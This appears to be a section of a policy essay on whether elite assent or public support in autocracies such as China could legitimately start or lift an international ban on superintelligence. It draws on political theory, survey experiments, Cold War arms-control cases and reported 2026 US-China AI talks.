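Rulers and citizens share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but rulers may gain more if the project succeeds. The ruler in the earlier example, who had 100 and stood to gain 40, should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 29%. Suppose an ordinary citizen also starts with 100 but would gain only 10, through cheaper goods and better medicine. The citizen should refuse any risk above about 9%. A project with a 20% risk would then pass a test of elite assent but fail a test of public support, even though the catastrophe would kill both the ruler and the citizen. These numbers are invented, but the buy-in condition is presumably meant to stop projects of this kind.

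John Locke gave the classic argument for asking citizens. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. He argued that a government may not even raise taxes without the consent of the majority, given directly or through their chosen representatives. A risk of extinction seems a much greater imposition than a tax, and a general whom the citizens did not choose cannot accept it for them.

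Locke thought people could consent tacitly, for example by using a country's roads. An autocratic government could claim that citizens who neither protest nor emigrate have consented in this way. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying when his only way off is to jump into the sea.

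Hume thought that almost all governments had begun in force or usurpation, and that people should obey them because society could not survive otherwise. He did not conclude that governments need their subjects' consent, so a follower of Hume could drop the demand for public support altogether. But that follower would still have no reason to describe the agreement of a few generals as the public's agreement.

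Describing a winning coalition's assent as the public's could also strengthen the rulers. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge criticised foreign governments and companies for letting anyone who holds power in a country borrow money and sell its resources in the people's name. These powers fund repression and give ambitious officers a reason to stage a coup. By analogy, if a winning coalition could meet a buy-in condition, it could also accept a risk of extinction in the people's name.

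One can answer that governments routinely sign treaties with autocrats. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state can commit the state regardless of how he came to office, and nobody takes his signature as evidence of what the public thinks. This seems a good answer as long as the agreement refers to the consent of governments, but it fails if campaigners call that consent "public buy-in".

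In practice, diplomats cannot safely question most members of a winning coalition. A foreign envoy who asked a Chinese general whether he personally supported Xi's AI policy would be inviting him to commit something close to treason. If campaigners published a list of people whose refusal could stop Xi, he could use it to decide whom to purge next. Envoys can question the officials whom the ruler has authorized to answer, but those officials will give the ruler's view, so a condition aimed at ten people would mostly collect the ruler's opinion.

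### The redundancy objection

Suppose five people can each stop a superintelligence project. If it goes ahead, all five have agreed to it, at least tacitly, so a rule requiring their agreement would never block a project that would otherwise have gone ahead. In a personalist regime, the rule would let the ruler build superintelligence if he wants to.

One reply is to require the agreement of more people than the ruler needs. Suppose he needs six of his ten coalition members to stay in power, and each of the ten has an independent 20% chance of opposing the project. A threshold of six would be met about 97% of the time, and a threshold of nine only about 38% of the time. But the ruler appoints these people. If he can replace two opponents with loyal supporters before the count, the chance of reaching nine rises to about 88%.

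Another reply is that silence does not imply agreement. The security chief in the earlier example kept quiet about a project he would rather have stopped. If most of his colleagues were doing the same, the project would have everyone's tacit assent but very little support. Requiring that each of them receive a full briefing and then vote could expose that lack of support. Even the briefing alone would help, since the allies Svolik describes cannot resist a power grab they never hear about.

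The vote has to be secret to protect the voters, but outsiders need some record to know that it took place. A ruler who runs the ballot can give outsiders that record without protecting the voters. In 2018, 2,958 delegates to China's National People's Congress voted to abolish the president's term limit and two voted against. Some of the 2,958 probably had doubts, but the count doesn't show how many. The same body's divided vote on the Three Gorges Dam suggests that its votes can be much more informative under a less dominant leader.

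A condition could also add a new check by requiring agreement from bodies that normally have no say, such as a scientific academy, a religious council or an elected assembly. This would work only if the ruler respected their refusal. Kuwait's elected National Assembly voted an ailing emir out of office in 2006, but in May 2024 another emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

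These three versions would block something only by giving people a veto they lack today, which the ruler could take back. The exception is a condition that works across borders. If the United States could not resume work until China's leaders agreed, their assent would add a constraint, because they cannot otherwise stop an American laboratory. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose could give each government this power to block the other. It would protect each country from the other's decisions, but would not protect either public if the two governments agreed.

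### Elites to keep the ban, the public to lift it

Elite assent and public support could instead serve different purposes. A ban cannot start or survive in China unless the people who would have to enforce it agree, so campaigners have to seek their agreement whatever they think of how the government came to power. Ending the ban would require public support as well as elite assent.

A public buy-in condition matters only when leaders want to lift the ban and the public does not. Voters in a democracy can then punish the government, but in an autocracy the pressure would have to come from abroad, through inspections, sanctions or refusing to supply chips. Voters in democracies would then partly be protecting people who have no vote. For example, if Washington and Beijing both had to approve an end to the ban, an American president might refuse because he feared losing the next election, and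 people in China would benefit even though nobody had consulted them.

That arrangement is unequal, and it is fragile because American voters may stop caring or change their minds. But she would have less protection if the Chinese leadership's assent were enough.

A more serious weakness of this division of labour is that the people whose assent is needed to start the ban will read the terms for ending it before they sign. The Chinese Communist Party already claims to represent the people, and is unlikely to accept a treaty that lets foreigners decide whether the people have been heard. A strict public test could therefore deprive the ban of its most important member. Negotiators might have to settle for letting each government certify its own public's support by a published method, with others able to criticise the certification but not overrule it. This rule would be weak, but it would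 at least force governments to produce some evidence.

Dividing the work this way still seems better than replacing the public with the elite. It gives campaigners a reason to talk to the people around Xi and Mohamed bin Zayed without pretending those people can accept the risk for everyone else. If nobody can establish what the public in some country thinks, the ban should stay, since an unnecessary delay is easier to correct than a superintelligence that escapes control. Someone who expects superintelligence to save millions of lives a year would see much more harm in that delay.

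### What could stand in for the public?

An opinion poll is the obvious substitute for a vote. In a survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey did not cover superintelligence, but it suggests that a poll on the subject might show strong support in China sooner than in the United States.

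People in autocracies also don't always answer polls honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When asked directly, about 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Some lists contain an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the average counts shows how many people agree with it. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%. People may speak more freely about AI than about the party, but perhaps not once the leadership has announced that superintelligence is a national goal.

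Local congresses include delegates whom residents elected. *Authoritarian Parochialism*, by the political scientist Melanie Manion, draws on surveys of 5,130 delegates to Chinese township, county and municipal congresses. It found that delegates see themselves as acting for their constituents instead of for the party, which makes them better stand-ins for the public than one might expect. But they deal mainly with local problems, the party heavily influences who can run, and a township congress has no authority over a national laboratory.

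Consultation on a new law would at least reach the right level of government. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes AI policymaking in China as highly contested, with academics and policy experts publishing their own drafts of an AI law. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both proposed sending a draft to the legislature, but economic problems took priority. If the government published a draft, anybody could comment on it, but companies and lawyers would probably send many of the comments, and officials would not have to follow any of them.

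A random sample of citizens could do better. In 2005 the township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, let a random sample of residents spend a day discussing a list of possible building projects. James Fishkin, Baogang He and their colleagues, who helped to organise it, reported that the residents preferred sewage works to more prestigious projects and that the local government followed their ranking. A Chinese public did decide something in this case, but officials had chosen the list and agreed in advance to respect the result. Xi seems unlikely to promise the same about superintelligence.

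John Rawls suggested a standard that requires less than a vote. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described an imaginary undemocratic society with a "consultation hierarchy", in which the government must hear representatives of each group, the representatives are free to dissent, and officials must answer their objections seriously. Rawls thought democracies should accept such a society as an equal. Saudi Arabia's appointed Shura Council does not meet this standard. To meet it, China would have to let some organised group openly oppose superintelligence and then publish a serious reply. Even a government that met the standard could still build superintelligence over the group's objections.

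### Do autocrats already respond to opinion?

Perhaps none of these substitutes is needed, because autocrats already adjust their policies to avoid discontent. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers posing as ordinary citizens wrote to Chinese officials.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted a request on the websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. The writer explained that he and his wife had lost their jobs and asked for help in getting *dibao*, a minimum income benefit. The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The first contained only the request. The second added that the writer and people in the same situation would work out what they could do together, the third that he would report the matter to higher officials, and the fourth that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

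| Version of the request | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Request only | 32% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% (not significantly different from 32%) |

The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand thought it would have no effect. It also raised the share of counties that replied publicly from 21% to about 32%. The officials evidently paid attention to even a small chance of trouble.

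Party membership did little to help the writer, although selectorate theory might predict favours for supporters. Chen and colleagues suggest that the regime's core supporters may be a much smaller group than its loyal members. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be nearly ten percentage points, and claims of loyalty did help in counties with active forums. Still, the result fits the idea that most party members belong, at best, to a large selectorate and not to the winning coalition.

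Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox" of Chinese cities in five waves during 2012 and 2013. The supposed writers included unemployed people, migrant workers, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur, and they asked about benefits, the minimum wage, business taxes and starting a company. The cities gave helpful answers to 43% of the letters. Earlier studies with similar methods found reply rates of 42% for American state legislators asked about unemployment and 33% for Italian local bureaucrats. The comparison slightly favors China, because an average Chinese city government of this kind serves nearly four million people and has far more staff than a state legislator.

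Distelhorst and Hou argue that governments answer citizens' letters because they need the information in them, and citizens will stop writing if nobody replies. Fear of protest cannot easily explain why a graduate who wants to open a shop got an answer, since he is unlikely to start a riot. Governments were more helpful in cities with more strikes and less farming, perhaps because more people there needed help from officials.

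Neither experiment tested whether public opinion changes policy. The officials only had to send information about existing rules. When Distelhorst and Hou read 100 real letters that cities had published, about three-quarters concerned public services such as pensions, roads and policing, and most of the rest concerned economic disputes. Officials had probably removed the most critical letters before publication. A mayor's willingness to explain how to claim a pension doesn't show how he would respond if residents objected to a national AI project, which he could not cancel.

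Higher-ranking officials do say they are open to suggestions. In *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, Pan, Meng and Yang used a list experiment on 1,377 provincial and city leaders to test whether they were willing to incorporate citizens' views into policy. The leaders were about as receptive to suggestions from the internet as to those from formal institutions, but those who saw relations between the state and citizens as hostile were less receptive to suggestions from the internet. An angry online campaign against superintelligence might therefore reach officials when they are less inclined to listen.

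Public pressure has a larger effect where it helps enforce rules the government has already made. China automatically records the hourly emissions of more than 24,000 major polluting plants and publishes the figures. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly chose which plants would face complaints from volunteers when they broke the limits. Compared with no complaints, public complaints on the social media site Weibo cut violations by more than 60%, and private ones by about 25%. When the researchers added ten likes and shares to a Weibo post, regulators became nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

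If Beijing had already accepted a ban, citizens might help to catch companies that break it. But they would need evidence of violations, and no public website shows what a data centre is training, whereas anyone can look up a factory's emissions. And if the leadership lifted the ban, regulators would have no rule to enforce.

Officials who tend to do what people ask are responsive, but their responsiveness does not give the people a veto. An official can be responsive for years because it suits him and stop when it no longer does, which is when a veto matters most. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between responsiveness, which may come from goodwill, and accountability, which requires that someone can punish the official.

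Chinese citizens have occasionally come close to a veto. In late November 2022, after nearly three years of strict Covid controls, protests broke out in many cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. Xi had publicly defended the policy that October, which suggests that the public forced him to retreat, but the virus was already escaping the controls and the economy was suffering, so it is hard to tell how much the protests mattered. The controls had confined people to their homes, whereas a superintelligence project might not affect anyone's daily life until it was too late to protest.

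Protesters may also win less than they wanted. In 2007 thousands of people marched in the coastal city of Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to a peninsula in the neighbouring city of Zhangzhou. The plant had explosions in 2013 and 2015. The move protected the people of Xiamen, but moving a data centre would not protect them from a superintelligence.

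## Could outsiders tell that elite assent was real, and would it last?

If negotiators won the agreement of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, they would still have to judge whether it was sincere, and the party deliberates in secret. In 2025 Ajirotutu and colleagues examined rumours that Xi was losing power and dismissed most of them because his media coverage and schedule had hardly changed. Real events were harder for outsiders to explain. General He Weidong disappeared from view that March, and the party did not announce his expulsion until October. If the party can wait seven months to confirm a general's fall, outsiders are unlikely to find out whether a general has doubts about an AI treaty.

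Subordinates also tell leaders what they want to hear. A leader may assure foreigners in good faith that his colleagues support a ban, because none of them dared to object. Ajirotutu and colleagues describe Chinese officials who "lie flat", complying superficially or doing nothing. Applause from such officials would not prove that they were enforcing a ban.

The coalition's members also change. Only one of the six officers who sat with Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022 is still there. If negotiators had won over all six that year, they would have to start again with the replacements for the other five.

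### Who would punish a broken promise?

A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would hurt the person who made it. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. James Fearon, who developed the idea in 1994, expected democracies to have an advantage because voters can punish a leader who bluffs.

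Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a politburo or junta can also make a leader's threats credible by punishing a leader who backs down. Its members must be able to act together against the leader and must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

Weeks tested this on disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A target that believes a threat should be less likely to resist, so she looked at how often targets responded with military action. She controlled for factors such as military power, alliances and the subject of the dispute. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, including one-party states, but targets were more likely to resist personalist rulers.

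In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected to this kind of data because many of the recorded disputes involved no explicit threat, and a target that takes no military action has not necessarily given in. When they looked only at explicit threats, they again found no advantage for democracies. Their criticism leaves Weeks's conclusion about democracies largely intact but makes her contrast with personalist rulers less certain.

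Everyone can see a leader back down when he threatens war and then does nothing, but one who secretly breaks a ban on superintelligence may not have to explain himself even to his colleagues. If they find out, they may approve, because cheating a rival can look prudent. So even a leader whose colleagues could remove him might go unpunished for breaking his word. This is an inference, since Weeks did not study secret treaty violations.

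If no one can punish a leader for breaking a commitment, foreigners learn from it only what he wants, or says he wants, now. Xi's colleagues might once have held him to a public commitment, but since the purges it is hard to see who would. The Al Nahyan brothers may still be able to restrain Mohamed bin Zayed, but they settle their differences in private, so foreigners have little reason to trust him more because of it.

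Such a leader could try to create an audience. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing sometimes shows resolve by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to break up and could turn against the government if it gives way. Beijing allowed protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented them and so kept more room to compromise. By analogy, a leadership would find it more awkward to build superintelligence after letting scientists and newspapers warn the public about it for years, though one alarming sentence in *Qiushi* is only a very small step towards that.

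### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

In *Breaking with Moscow* (1985), Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described the decision to sign. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, consulted the military, which told him to go ahead because, without international controls, nobody would know what the country did. The generals refused to give up their weapons, and the Politburo accepted this.

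The programme then grew, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas traced the expansion to secret decrees of the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers in the early 1970s, when Leonid Brezhnev was general secretary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. By 1974 the government had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drugs company.

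So the top leadership approved both the convention and the programme that violated it. Shevchenko's account of the Politburo's reasoning comes from one defector's memoir, but the decrees fit it well. The military's assent to the treaty was also real in a sense, because the generals could have resisted and chose not to, but they agreed because they expected the treaty to change nothing.

The case weakens the claim that collective leadership keeps a ruler honest. Brezhnev's colleagues had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and could presumably have removed Brezhnev, but they had no reason to punish him for a violation they had approved.

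Outsiders took a long time to find out. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a study showing that most of the victims were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

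The secret programme also survived the deaths of Brezhnev and the two leaders who followed him. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Mikhail Gorbachev approved its plan for the second half of the 1980s. Later leaders thus kept to the decision to cheat more faithfully than to the public promise, perhaps because only the programme had institutes, budgets and staff.

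Large data centres are harder to hide than fermenters because they use so much electricity. But just as a biological weapons plant could pass as a vaccine factory, a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same as one serving ordinary customers.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not yet agreed to anything as demanding as the convention, but their recent talks let outsiders compare what each government says it has accepted.

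President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke more specifically of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump Wraps China Visit*), but the spokesman did not mention one. The problem went beyond AI, as each government referred to agreements that the other did not immediately confirm (Mulrenan, *US presidency*, 2026).

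The Chinese officials involved came mostly from economic policy. Sheehan reports that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, was said to have helped set up the dialogue, though his ministry has little to do with AI. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side at trade talks in New York that also covered AI, with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on the US side (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

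At the previous talks, in Geneva in 2024, the foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation, with support from the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries. He Lifeng is closer to Xi than those diplomats were, so his assent probably means more. But he does not regulate AI companies, and the published accounts of the New York talks do not name any Chinese official who does. Sheehan sees this as a general difficulty, since officials who are good at dealing with Americans often lack real power, and those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners.

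According to CBS News, the two countries set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the Washington summit later that month, and both governments announced the channel. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, so either side could stay silent about an accident without breaking the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had a slightly different emphasis, saying the presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (*Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

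On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that their pledge on military AI also meant that AI should not act autonomously in major operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

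In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The account does not mention a military pledge, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel. Bessent may still be right, since Xi's general demand for human control would cover weapons. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their accounts. The Shenzhen pledge is weaker evidence of Chinese assent because Beijing has not published it in its own words.

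The United States and China have committed to talks and to a channel for incidents, but they have not defined which incidents it covers. According to the American account, they have also promised to keep humans involved in major military operations. They have not agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

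### After Xi

A ban that depends on Xi's word might not outlast him. When Mao died in 1976, his chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold all of Mao's policy decisions. Within about two years Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred Hua and begun to dismantle many of those policies. Not all of Deng's rules lasted either. Xi abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which dated from the 1982 constitution.

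An heir's assent would not solve this problem, because negotiators might win over Xi's deputy and then see him purged. Ajirotutu and colleagues recount how often the party's second-ranking leaders have fallen. Mao eliminated Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng removed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang.

Some Chinese policies outlive the leaders who made them. The one-child policy survived three changes of leader, partly because hundreds of thousands of officials made their living by enforcing it. A ban on superintelligence would probably last longer if it had its own inspectorate, staff and career ladder than if it depended on Xi's personal conviction.

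The party congress in autumn 2027 will be an early test of whether assent lasts, though probably not under a new leader. Thomas and Tsering, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, expect Xi to present himself there as indispensable and to keep choosing officials for loyalty. The test would then be whether new officials keep commitments that their predecessors negotiated for him. He Lifeng and Wang Yi will both be in their seventies, past the usual retirement age. It would be a modestly good sign if they left and their successors still staffed the incident channel and attended the dialogue.

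Thomas and Tsering also suggest watching official language. State media credit Xi with having "personally planned, personally instructed and personally implemented" his most important initiatives. If they began to describe limits on AI this way, ignoring those limits would become much more dangerous for officials. After Xi's death, however, the same phrase could put the limits at risk, because a new leader who wanted to break with him would know which policies to drop first.

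Xi's departure could also make a ban more secure. If several factions had to share power, as they did after Mao, each might be able to block a change, which by Tsebelis's argument would make an existing ban hard to lift. A weak new leader who needed the generals might instead win their support with a secret AI programme, and nobody can yet say which outcome is more likely.

Succession is less uncertain in the Gulf. The Saudi crown prince already governs, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince is vice-chairman of its AI council, so negotiators could seek the assent of the present ruler and the probable next one together. Chinese negotiators also have reason to worry about succession in the United States, which left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, under a new president, less than three years after concluding it.

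### Evidence that is hard to fake

Evidence of assent is useful only if an insincere government would be less likely to produce it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a government means to keep a ban. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would give a speech supporting the ban, hearing the speech should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 53%. If 40% of sincere governments but only 5% of insincere ones would cancel a major AI project, a cancellation should raise the estimate from 50% to about 89%, and the lack of one should lower it to about 39%. These probabilities are invented, but a cancellation is probably stronger evidence than a speech.

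The table ranks six kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement based on the cases in this section.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | China so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Almost none, since the leader can give a different speech next year | Xi has repeatedly called for human control |
| Party documents | Low, although officials study and quote them | *Qiushi* has warned of a threat to human survival |
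| Laws | Moderate, because companies plan around them and repeal is visible | No known law requires permission to train a frontier model |
| Budgets | High if outsiders can see what the money buys, otherwise very low | No known budget for enforcing a ban |
| Cancelled projects | High, because the government loses capability and angers the sponsors | No known cancellation on grounds of extreme risk |
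| Inspections | Highest, because the government has to deceive people who are on the site | None offered for AI |

A budget is useful evidence only if somebody can check it. For years the Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles, but in 1989 Gorbachev announced that the true figure was 77 billion. If China announced spending on AI safety, that would be little better evidence than a speech unless the money paid for inspectors and laboratories that foreigners could visit.

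Cancellations can also mislead. In 2021 Beijing banned Bitcoin mining, in which warehouses full of specialised computers compete to earn digital currency. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% that May to zero in July, but was back at around 21% by January 2022. The leadership's assent to the ban was apparently sincere, and many mines did close or move abroad, but some people with computers and cheap electricity had evidently kept mining in secret.

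Inspections did much better under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant at Votkinsk until 2001, so an arrangement Gorbachev had accepted lasted through Yeltsin's presidency and into Vladimir Putin's. After the inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that the United States and its NATO allies judged to violate the treaty. Inspectors can find only what they have access to. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme.

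Inspectors also need the host government's permission, and if the government withdraws it, that may be the clearest warning that assent has ended. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. A government with a large stock of installed AI chips might need only months after expelling inspectors to build advanced AI, which would leave other countries little time to respond.
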